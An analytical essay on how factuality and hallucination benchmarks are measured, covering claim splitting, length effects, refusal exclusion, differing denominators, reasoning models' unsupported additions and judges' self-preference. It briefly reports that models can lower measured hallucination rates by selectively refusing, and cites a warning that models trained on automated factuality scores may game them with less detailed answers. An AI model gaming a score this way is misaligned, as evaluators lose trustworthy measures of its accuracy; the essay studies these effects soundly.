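Dividing the number of wrong claims by the total number of claims removes the effect of length in the formula. If 1% of claims are wrong, the claim-level rate is 1% whether an answer has 5 claims or 50. But the rate depends on what counts as a claim.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is an influential version of this approach. A language model splits each biography written by the tested model into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and an automated checker searches Wikipedia for support for each one. The score is the share of facts with support, averaged over all the biographies and excluding refusals.

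The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" contains one error, because she won two. One splitter might extract two claims, her birthplace and the three prizes, for a score of 50%. Another might extract three claims by separating the fact that she won Nobel Prizes from the number she won, for a score of 67%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner et al., 2024) tested several splitting methods and found that FActScore is sensitive to the choice. Replacing the model that splits the answers could therefore change the scores even if the model that checks the claims stayed the same.

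A fixed splitter can still divide text from two model generations differently if their writing styles differ. If newer models write dense sentences that the splitter leaves whole, it counts fewer claims, so each error makes up a larger share of the total than it would in an older model's plainer prose.

Claim-level scores also reward padding. An answer with 16 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones scores 80%. If the model adds ten obvious truths, such as that Curie was a scientist, the score rises to 87% (26 out of 30) with the same four errors. *Core* (Jiang et al., 2024) showed that adding obvious or repetitive claims inflates FActScore, and proposed scoring only distinct, informative claims. A wordier generation of models can therefore look worse on a leaderboard that counts whole answers and better on one that counts claims.

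The opposite strategy is to write very little. A model that states three facts it is sure of can score 100%. To discourage this, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, combined accuracy with a measure of how much the answer contains. Their automated judge, SAFE, splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, discards claims irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google searches. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not, then

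precision = *S* ÷ (*S* + *N*),

recall = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1,

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*K* is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. It can decide which of two models wins, as in this made-up comparison:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 20 | 60 |
| Unsupported claims | 2 | 15 |
| Precision | 91% | 80% |
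| F1@K with *K* = 20 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| F1@K with *K* = 64 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

Wei and colleagues reported results for *K* = 64 and *K* = 178, both of which favour long answers. Neither value is wrong, since readers want different amounts of detail, but the choice of *K* largely determines how a terse older model compares with a wordier newer one.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) made two changes in *VeriScore*. They extract only verifiable claims, which leaves out opinions, advice and hypothetical statements. They also set *K* for each kind of question at the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. This adapts the standard to the task. But if an operator recalculated *K* after adding a generation of wordier models, the older models' scores could fall even though their answers had not changed.

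Claim-level precision may depend on response length even with a perfect splitter. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers have lower precision. They tested three explanations and concluded that the main one was that models use up their most reliable knowledge and move on to facts they know less well. They found less support for the other two, that early errors cause later ones and that long contexts confuse the model.

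If that is right, *q* rises with *n*, and a model that writes 60 claims will have a higher error rate than one that writes 20, even if their first 20 claims are equally good. An evaluator could compare them fairly by asking both for the same amount of detail, or by scoring only the first 20 claims from each. Correcting for length with the formula above isn't enough, because the formula assumes that *q* stays constant.

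*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model rewarded directly by an automated factuality score during training may learn to raise that score partly by writing less detailed or less relevant answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows how much the unit of counting can affect the measured improvement between models. On ChatGPT traffic, the faster version of GPT-5 had a 26% lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, and a 44% lower share of answers with at least one major factual error. For the reasoning version, compared with o3, the reductions were 65% and 78%. The answer-level measure also leaves out minor errors, so the change of unit may not account for the whole difference.

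### Leaving out refused articles

Vectara leaves refused articles out of its hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by refusing. The size of the drop depends on which articles the model refuses.

Vectara's current collection has 3,792 articles of low complexity and 3,939 of high complexity. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 6% of the first group and 14% of the second, for an overall rate of 10.1%. If it refuses 5% of the collection, all chosen at random from the complex articles, its published rate falls only to 9.9%. If it would have hallucinated on every article it refuses, the same number of refusals lowers the rate to 5.3%.

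The published figures can't distinguish these cases, but they do set limits. For a model with answer rate *A* and published rate *r*, the rate on all articles would lie between

*A* × *r* and *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*).

In the second case, that is from 5.1% to 10.1%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models at launch included only models with answer rates of at least 95%, so selective refusal could hide at most 5 percentage points. This cutoff guards against large distortions, but it doesn't settle the order of two models a point or two apart unless both answered almost everything.

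The older leaderboard avoided the problem by scoring only documents that every model had summarised. All models were then scored on the same documents, but a single model's refusal removed a document for all of them. If the most cautious models refused the hardest documents, the test became easier for every model.

Counting every refusal as a failure would remove the incentive to refuse, but it would also penalise models for following instructions. Vectara's prompt tells them to decline if the text is unreadable or lacks enough content to summarise. A refusal is therefore the right answer to a garbled article, and a plausible but invented summary is the kind of error the leaderboard is meant to detect.

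When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, the user may get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company, Artificial Analysis, included these replacement answers in Fable 5's scores. Another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

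Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's AA-Omniscience test. Including those answers is reasonable for measuring what a customer receives, but less suitable for comparing the models themselves. If 22% of all the answers were wrong, the error rate for Fable 5's own answers could be between 14% and 24%, depending on how many of the errors came from Opus.

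### A different set of questions for every model

AA-Omniscience includes abstentions but not correct answers in the denominator of its hallucination rate, so two models with the same number of wrong answers can have very different rates.

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 did so on the first version of the benchmark. Jackson and colleagues report that Haiku, a small model from 2025, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 answered 65.4% correctly and had a rate of 63.6%. The share of all questions that each model answered wrongly is

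Haiku: (100% − 16%) × 0.26 = 22%,

Fable 5: (100% − 65.4%) × 0.636 = 22%.

Fable's hallucination rate is more than twice Haiku's, but over the whole test both models would give about the same number of false answers, and Fable would give four times as many correct ones. The table adds GPT-5.5, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate. The last row excludes partial answers.

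| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 16% | 65% | 57% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| Wrong, share of correct and wrong answers | 58% | 25% | 39% |

Haiku has the lowest rate of the three by Artificial Analysis's definition and the highest in the last row. Each denominator has a reasonable use. Dividing by all questions estimates how often a user with similar questions would receive a false answer. Dividing by the answers given is more useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it, but it has the same weakness as Vectara's rate, since a model could lower its rate by answering only the questions that are easiest for it.

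Artificial Analysis chose its denominator to isolate guessing, which neither of the other denominators does. Jackson and colleagues argue in their launch article that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in tasks such as coding. Most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing.

The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, defines it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142%. The model actually answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

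Guessing rates are also hard to compare across generations because each model's rate comes from a different set of questions. Haiku's rate covers 84% of the test and Fable 5's only 35%. The questions a knowledgeable model still misses are probably more obscure, and a model may guess more or less readily on obscure questions than on familiar ones.

Suppose a test has 50 questions on familiar topics and 50 on obscure ones. Two models each give a wrong answer to 70% of the familiar questions they don't know and 20% of the obscure ones, and abstain on the rest. The older model knows 10 of the familiar answers and none of the obscure ones, so it gives 28 + 10 = 38 wrong answers to the 90 questions it doesn't know, a rate of 42%. The newer model knows 40 of the familiar answers and none of the obscure ones, so it gives 7 + 10 = 17 wrong answers to the 60 questions it doesn't know, a rate of 28%.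 The newer model's rate is lower because it knows more of the familiar answers, but it is no more likely to abstain on either kind of question when it doesn't know the answer.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more answers. If Haiku learned the answers to a fifth of the test, all on questions where it used to abstain, its accuracy would rise from 16% to 36%. It would give no more wrong answers than before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 26% to 34% because the same errors would make up a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate would fall only if enough of the new correct answers replaced wrong ones. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate on the first version was 9 points higher than Fable 5's, but the share of all questions it answered wrongly was only about 2 points higher.

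Partially correct answers also affect the rate, though less. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% correctly. Its published hallucination rate of 72.6% implies that it answered 23.8% incorrectly and 2.4% partially correctly. If the judge had graded the partially correct answers as incorrect, the rate would have been 80%. When a model answers most questions correctly, grading a few percent of them differently can change the rate substantially, because the denominator includes only the questions it did not answer correctly.

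Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which avoids the changing denominator:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention or partial answer earns nothing. Fable 5 scores about 43 and Haiku about −6 on the first version under this rule. A model gains on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold is 50% because the penalty equals the reward, and it would be too low for, say, medical questions if a false answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

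A model that never answered anything would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested at launch, and its hallucination rate would be 0%. Jackson and colleagues considered such a model unlikely in practice, since the most cautious one they tested attempted 42% of the questions. A later edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard came close to this case, listing MiniCPM5-1B first on hallucination rate at 1%. Almost none of that model's answers were wrong, but the rate doesn't show how many were right.

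The share of wrong answers on the revised benchmark, version 1.1, can be calculated from the net score. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon has the lower share of wrong answers whichever of the three denominators is used.

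Artificial Analysis uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, instead of the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. A model that always abstained would get 5 of the 15 points available for these two measures. GPT-5, with 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate at launch, would get slightly less, at 4.9.

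These weights can penalise a correct answer. The revised benchmark has 3,000 questions. On the rounded figures, Fable 5.1 answered 2,040 correctly and 660 wrongly, and gave partial answers or abstained on 300. It earns 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucinations, or 8.36 in total. If it answered 30 more questions correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. The total would fall to 8.35, although the model would have made no additional errors. Replacing an abstention with a correct answer lowers the total whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions that the model doesn't answer correctly.

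Publishing the numbers of correct, partial, wrong and unattempted answers for every model would let readers choose the denominator that suits their purpose. To compare how readily two models guess, an operator could calculate the rate only on questions that both failed to answer correctly. In the example with familiar and obscure topics, there are 60 such questions, and both models have a rate of 28% on them. This works well for two models, but a whole leaderboard would need a separate comparison for each pair, because the questions that every model missed would be few and unusually obscure.

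## Reasoning models and statements the source does not contain

When Vectara launched its current leaderboard in November 2025, it reported high hallucination rates for some of the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Vectara described the models with high rates as "thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

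One explanation is that reasoning leads a model to infer more from the article or add more to it, so its summaries really do contain more errors. Another is that the judge counts sound inferences and benign additions as errors, so part of the gap comes from what the leaderboard measures. Both could be true, since a model may add more than others even if most of its additions are harmless.

The November figures aren't enough to answer this, because the models differ in much more than reasoning and don't divide cleanly into reasoning and non-reasoning groups. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) class Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a reasoning model too. They had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations and measured the share of facts in each summary that the conversation supported. GPT-5 came first with 96.4% and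 Flash-Lite scored 95.6%, whereas Flash-Lite ranked above GPT-5 on Vectara's leaderboard. Pairs of closely related models provide better evidence.

### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, shortly after V3, which does not reason before answering. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares the two models' summaries of the roughly 1,000 articles in Vectara's older test set. Vectara graded the summaries first with HHEM and then with the method of Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard, averaging the verdicts of two prompted judges at a time. It did the same for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and non-reasoning model GPT-4o.

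| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1 was 10.4 points worse than V3 according to HHEM, but only 1.1 to 1.4 points worse according to the prompted judges. Vectara called R1's rate "significantly higher" under every method, but with about 1,000 articles per model, the prompted judges' gaps have a margin of error of around 1.5 points. For OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which model scored worse depended on the judge, and the differences are also small enough to be chance. HHEM's gap between R1 and V3 is the only one in the table that clearly isn't due to chance.

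Vectara suspected that R1 wrote many borderline summaries that happened to fall just under HHEM's cutoff of 0.5. The published statistics suggest otherwise. R1's scores had a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.23. If all the flagged summaries had scored just under 0.5 and all the others had shared a single score, the standard deviation would have been only 0.13. Many of the flagged summaries therefore probably scored well below the cutoff, and lowering it slightly would not have closed the gap. (The standard deviation that Vectara gives for V3, 0.06, must be a mistake or come from other data, because it is too small for a mean of 0.92 with 3.9% of scores under 0.5.)

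### What people found in the summaries

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a follow-up with human labels. Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five annotators read both summaries and separated benign hallucinations from the rest, using FaithBench's definition of "benign".

| Human label | R1 | V3 | Difference |
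|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 4 | 31 | −27 |
| Benign hallucination | 33 | 7 | +26 |
| Other hallucination | 13 | 12 | +1 |

Of R1's 27 extra hallucinated summaries, 26 were benign. In one typical case, R1 called *Weekly Idol* "a South Korean television show", but the article said only that it is a show hosted by a comedian and a rapper. R1's description is true and easy to guess from the hosts' names.

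Vectara warns that its way of choosing articles may have inflated R1's share of benign hallucinations, which matters for any claim about R1's summaries in general. But these are the right articles to sample for explaining the gap between the two models' HHEM hallucination rates. An article on which HHEM gives both models the same verdict adds equally to both rates, so the whole gap comes from articles on which the verdicts differ.

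The labels also allow a rough estimate of the gap under each definition. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, so it must have flagged R1's summary in 40 to 46 of the 50 pairs. Its overall gap of 10.4 points then implies that it flagged only one of the two summaries for about 12% to 17% of all articles. If the 50 pairs are typical of those articles, the human labels on them would make R1's hallucination rate about 7 to 9 points higher than V3's when benign additions count as hallucinations, and about 0.3 points higher when they don't. The second figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so R1 may still make harmful errors more often than V3, but not nearly often enough to account for the 10.4-point gap.

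By Vectara's own definition, at most 3 of HHEM's flags on R1's summaries were wrong. HHEM did worse on V3, where it passed 12 to 15 summaries that the annotators marked as hallucinated. The larger problem is that the two models' hallucinated summaries differ in severity. In this sample, 63% of V3's hallucinated summaries contained something worse than a benign addition, compared with 28% of R1's.

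Vectara also concluded from the labels that HHEM is better than prompted judges at catching benign hallucinations. A judge prompted with a simple question agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, and one told to analyse each sentence agreed on 78%. But 46 of the 50 summaries were hallucinated, so a judge that flagged everything would have agreed on 92%, more than HHEM did. If benign additions counted as acceptable, HHEM's agreement on R1 could be at most 46%, while a judge that passed everything would reach 74%. Nobody can tell from these figures which judge is better without first deciding whether benign additions such as "South Korean" are errors.

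### Whether more reasoning means more unsupported statements

R1 and V3 also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning causes the additions. To test whether it does, Vectara gave V3 the reasoning R1 had written about each article and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, a difference of about six summaries. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. R1's reasoning therefore doesn't appear to have caused additions in V3's summaries. The additions seem to come from how R1 writes its final answer, which DeepSeek's training shaped, but testing that directly would require a version of R1 with its reasoning switched off.

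The gap also varies widely between developers. In the same post, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 1.3% without thinking and 1.8% with it, while Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also links hallucination on factual questions to how a model is trained. Models trained to reason only by imitating another model, or only by reinforcement learning, were more prone to subtle hallucinations than those given a fuller sequence of training.

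Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the HHEM scores showed. The share of unsupported facts was 4.3% for R1 and 3.8% for V3. For Qwen3-235B it was 6.1% in the thinking version and 4.7% in the ordinary one, and for GLM-4.6 it was 4.5% in both. R1's summaries also covered more of the key facts (71.7%, compared with 60.1% for V3), so the gap would probably be wider if measured by the share of summaries with at least one unsupported fact. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached a balanced accuracy of 87% against human labels. The small gap would be expected if the judge tended to pass benign additions, as prompted judges did in Vectara's follow-up, and the difference between the models consisted mostly of such additions.

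The cleanest comparison varies only the amount of reasoning within one model. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) does this for GPT-5 on 100 documents each of instructions, scientific papers and tables. As the reasoning setting rose from minimal to high, two trained detectors, AlignScore and SummaC, scored the summaries steadily lower for consistency with the source. Yuan and Zhang call this "over-thinking".

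Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such trend. On scientific papers, its AlignScore was 0.88 with no reasoning, 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens and 0.75 with 1,024. The SummaC score was highest at 1,024 tokens, where AlignScore was lowest. Because the two scores conflict, it's hard to say how reasoning affected the summaries. Both detectors are small trained models, like HHEM, and neither distinguishes true additions from false ones, so the decline for GPT-5 could reflect either kind.

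Yuan and Zhang also had people rate the faithfulness of GPT-5 and of four ways of prompting GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. GPT-5 scored highest, at 4.42 out of 5, and the lowest GPT-4.1 score was 3.98. A reasoning model can therefore be more faithful than a non-reasoning model, even if its own faithfulness falls when it reasons for longer.

*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids judges by asking models about simulated worlds in which a program can determine the right answer. In a grid world, turning on thinking reduced mistakes about what was visible, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. It increased mistakes about causes and future events, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. On questions about a computer terminal session,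 however, more thinking made Sonnet more accurate in every category.

So reasoning can produce false inferences that would count as hallucinations under any definition. But the causal questions in *HalluWorld* require inference, whereas a summary can usually stay with what the article states. The amount of reasoning also may not be the only cause. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models without any source text, reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

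### Four hard cases

The "Do not infer" rule in Vectara's current prompt, read literally, is stricter than requiring that the article support the summary. A more lenient rule would accept any addition that is true and relevant. All the cases below except the last are made up.

| Article | Summary | "Do not infer" | Supported by the article? | True additions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose from $40 million to $50 million | Sales rose by 25% | Error | Yes | Accepted |
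| Dated 14 March; a fire broke out "yesterday" | The fire broke out on 13 March | Error | Yes | Accepted |
| The ECB raised interest rates | The European Central Bank raised interest rates | Error | Disputed | Accepted |
| *Weekly Idol* has two named hosts | *Weekly Idol* is a South Korean show | Error | No | Accepted |

A reader can derive the percentage and the date from the article using only arithmetic and a calendar. The acronym is harder to resolve because ECB can also stand for the England and Wales Cricket Board. The mention of interest rates shows which meaning is intended, but only to a reader who knows what the bank does. Whether this counts as knowledge of the language or of the world is a matter of opinion.

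Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to define these distinctions more precisely. A sentence is "explicitly supported" if the document states an equivalent for everything in it, and "implicitly supported" if the document logically implies it without stating it. It is "out-dependent" if it follows only from the document combined with outside knowledge, and "fabricated" if it doesn't follow even with that knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent sentence.

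Even specialists apply such distinctions differently. One article in FaithBench says the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. FaithBench's annotators all accepted the sentence as consistent, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it as out-dependent because a reader has to know when the 46th prize took place. One of Vectara's own labels is also questionable. Its post describes R1's summary of an article on the film *Rio* as a benign hallucination because R1 added the word "animated". But R1 also wrote that the sequel "premiered" on the date the article says it "was released". Films often premiere before their release, so the post may have overlooked a real error.

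There are good arguments for a strict rule. Someone checking a contract summary against the contract can't trace an outside fact, and a company's internal documents may use a familiar term in an unfamiliar sense. A lenient judge would also have to identify which additions are true, and if its training data ends in 2024, it may reject a correct one about 2026. That would count against newer models, which are likely to have been trained on data from 2026. The argument for leniency is that a rate that includes cases like "South Korean" will mislead anyone who takes it as a measure of false statements.

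### Which models each rule favours

Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench articles, written by FaithBench's original models and by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-8B. Across all models, about 15% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document. Counting out-dependent and ambiguous sentences as failures too raises the failure rate to about 25%. Under a literal ban on inference, implicitly supported sentences also count as failures, and the rate rises to about 38%.

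GPT-5 scores much better under a lenient rule. Only 6% of its sentences were fabricated or contradictory, which is far better than average, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. If those are counted too, its rate rises to 22%, only slightly better than average. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which is not a reasoning model, also had 16% in that middle group, the joint highest share. Some recent models may therefore tend to add outside knowledge whether or not they are reasoning models.

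A lenient rule does not favour every newer model either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had the fewest fabricated or contradictory sentences at 3%, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, had the most at 32%. Qwen3-8B is very small, so its size may matter more than its generation.

In practice, the choice of judge often determines which rule applies. Ding and colleagues found that prompted judges, including GPT-5, mostly mistook out-dependent sentences for supported ones. Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge also accepts most benign additions, and reasoning models do well on its leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate there was 7.6%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. Part of that lead comes from a data-to-text task, but Gemini also had the lower rate on article summaries alone, at 14% compared with 20% for GPT-4o.

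The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a later version of R1 at 9.8%, also lower than GPT-4o. With HHEM as the judge, the original R1's rate was almost ten times GPT-4o's. The different R1 version and tasks could explain some of this reversal, but it would also occur if HHEM penalized statements the source does not contain and FaithJudge mostly didn't.

### What the judge reads

Vectara's judge, HHEM, receives neither the candidate model's reasoning nor the instruction not to infer, so it can't mark a summary down just for breaking that instruction. A percentage correctly calculated from the article's figures breaks the instruction, but HHEM should still pass the summary if it detects that the figures support the percentage.

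Hiding the reasoning from the judge makes sense if the test is meant to measure what users receive. A model may consider a false interpretation, reject it and write an accurate summary, and a judge that also read the reasoning might flag the rejected idea. The reasoning also isn't a reliable guide to the answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* describes a "think-answer mismatch", in which the final answer doesn't match the reasoning before it.

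The drawback is that a judge may not see how the model reached a sound inference. If a summary gives the total of nine figures from different pages, the model's working might help a judge check it. The judge would still have to check each figure against the article, since a confident but wrong calculation could lead it to pass an error.

Hidden reasoning can also affect which summaries are scored. In *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS-20B often exceeded its token limit at the medium and high reasoning settings. If a model reached its limit on a summarisation test before writing a summary, the missing summary could be counted as a refusal and excluded from the hallucination rate. The articles excluded this way might be the ones that require the most reasoning.

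### A test that would decide

Human labels could help distinguish between the two explanations. If reasoning makes models less accurate, fabricated and contradictory statements should become more common when a model reasons more. If the gap comes mainly from the definition, those errors should stay about as common while implied statements and true additions increase.

A suitable study would have the same model summarise the same articles with reasoning on and off, and include older models for comparison. The prompt should keep summary length roughly constant. Annotators who don't know which model wrote each summary would then sort its statements into the categories used by Ding and colleagues, looking up outside facts where necessary. The articles should be a random sample of the whole test set. Vectara's 50 pairs show why HHEM's scores for R1 and V3 differ, but they can't show how many harmful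 errors each model makes on articles where HHEM gave both summaries the same label.

The study also needs new articles and models. R1 and V3 summarised the older, shorter articles under a prompt that told them to use only the passage but did not explicitly forbid inference. Nobody has published comparable labels for Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, so benign additions could make up a larger or smaller share of that figure than of R1's.

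If 10% of one model's summaries contain a benign addition and 2% of another's do, labeling about 135 summaries from each would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. Detecting a rise in harmful errors from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 from each. A few hundred labels could therefore show whether benign additions explain a gap as wide as R1's, but ruling out a small increase in harmful errors would take thousands.

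## Judges' preferences for certain styles and model families

A judge's verdict may also depend on an answer's style or on which model wrote it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews research on judges' biases toward fluent prose, long answers, appeals to authority, attractive formatting and their own output. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers, whereas a judge for a hallucination leaderboard decides whether a single answer is right. A bias therefore affects comparisons between model generations only if it also appears in single-answer grading and the trait that triggers it is more common in one generation than another.

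Position bias doesn't meet the first condition, because a judge that sees only one answer can't be influenced by the order of answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of two answers and found that the verdict changed in 32% of cases for their weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and in 12% to 15% for MiniMax's models. Other biases found in side-by-side tests may carry over to judging single answers, but probably in a weaker form. A slight preference can decide between two nearly equal answers, but it changes a right-or-wrong verdict only when that verdict is already close. Some biases also depend on information that leaderboards don't supply. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favour answers labelled as recent, but neither Vectara nor Artificial Analysis gives its judge a date.

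### The judge's own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own answers more favourably than others do, and family preference extends this to models from the same developer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference in 2024 to a judge's ability to recognise its own text. Another proposed explanation is familiarity, since judges tend to give higher scores to text they can easily predict. Either mechanism could favour one generation, because a judge probably writes more like the models of its own period. Vectara's HHEM is a partial exception because it writes no summaries and so has no output of its own to favour.

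GPT-5 may also pass more of its own answers than of GPT-3.5's because it makes fewer mistakes, so a study of self-preference needs an independent standard of truth. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers, including multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge. On these questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 52% of side-by-side comparisons. When only one answer was right and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct more than 80% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in 73% of cases.

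Even the 73% may have little to do with authorship. A judge that got a question wrong probably can't identify the right answer, so it might accept any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a multiple-choice reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers 6.5 points less often than other models'. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

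This offers little reassurance about leaderboards, because a newer model's errors fall mostly on hard questions, which the judge may not be able to answer either. The judge would then miss a larger share of the newer model's errors than of an older model's, whoever built the two models. On AA-Omniscience, giving the judge a reference answer largely solves this problem. The models' answers there are also so short (for example, "24.8") that a judge has little style to recognise.

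*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the best test of self-preference in single-answer grading. Twelve judges gave yes/no verdicts on whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or passing a code test. For answers that had failed, the researchers calculated the ratio of how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

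On the instruction-following test, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On the coding test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, which could mean 2% against 0.1% or 40% against 2%, so the ratio alone doesn't give the size of the bias. The ratio was still about 14 among the answers that the twelve judges found hardest to grade, so general difficulty doesn't explain it. GPT-5 may still have misread its own code for the same reason it wrote the code wrongly, a possibility that Roytburg and colleagues' control addresses. Among the open-weight judges, self-preference was much weaker in yes/no verdicts than in side-by-side choices.

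Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, where GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Self-preference was stronger on requirements about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, so it should bias a factual test less than the 4.6 points suggest.

Another pattern in the HealthBench results is that six of the smaller judges underrated GPT-5 by 5 to 13 points relative to the panel, and all six overrated both Llama 4 models. Poor accuracy, rather than bias against a strong new model, could explain most of this if GPT-5 really was among the best models and the Llama models among the worst. An inaccurate judge shrinks every gap between models' scores, so it will underrate the best models and overrate the worst even if it has no preference for any style.

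Human ratings offer another independent standard. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models on six qualities, including faithfulness and factual correctness. The nine models then graded the same answers one at a time. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it is from the same family).

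Here γ is the bonus that a judge gives its own answer over an unrelated model's answer that people rated equally. It was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at roughly 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1. That is small, but about the size of the gap between those two models' scores. The bonus was larger than usual for factual correctness. On faithfulness, Llama 3 8B judged its own answers markedly more harshly than other models' answers.

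The GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of the older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A Claude judge might therefore distort a comparison between Claude and Llama more than one between an old Claude and a new one, because part of the increase cancels when both models receive it.

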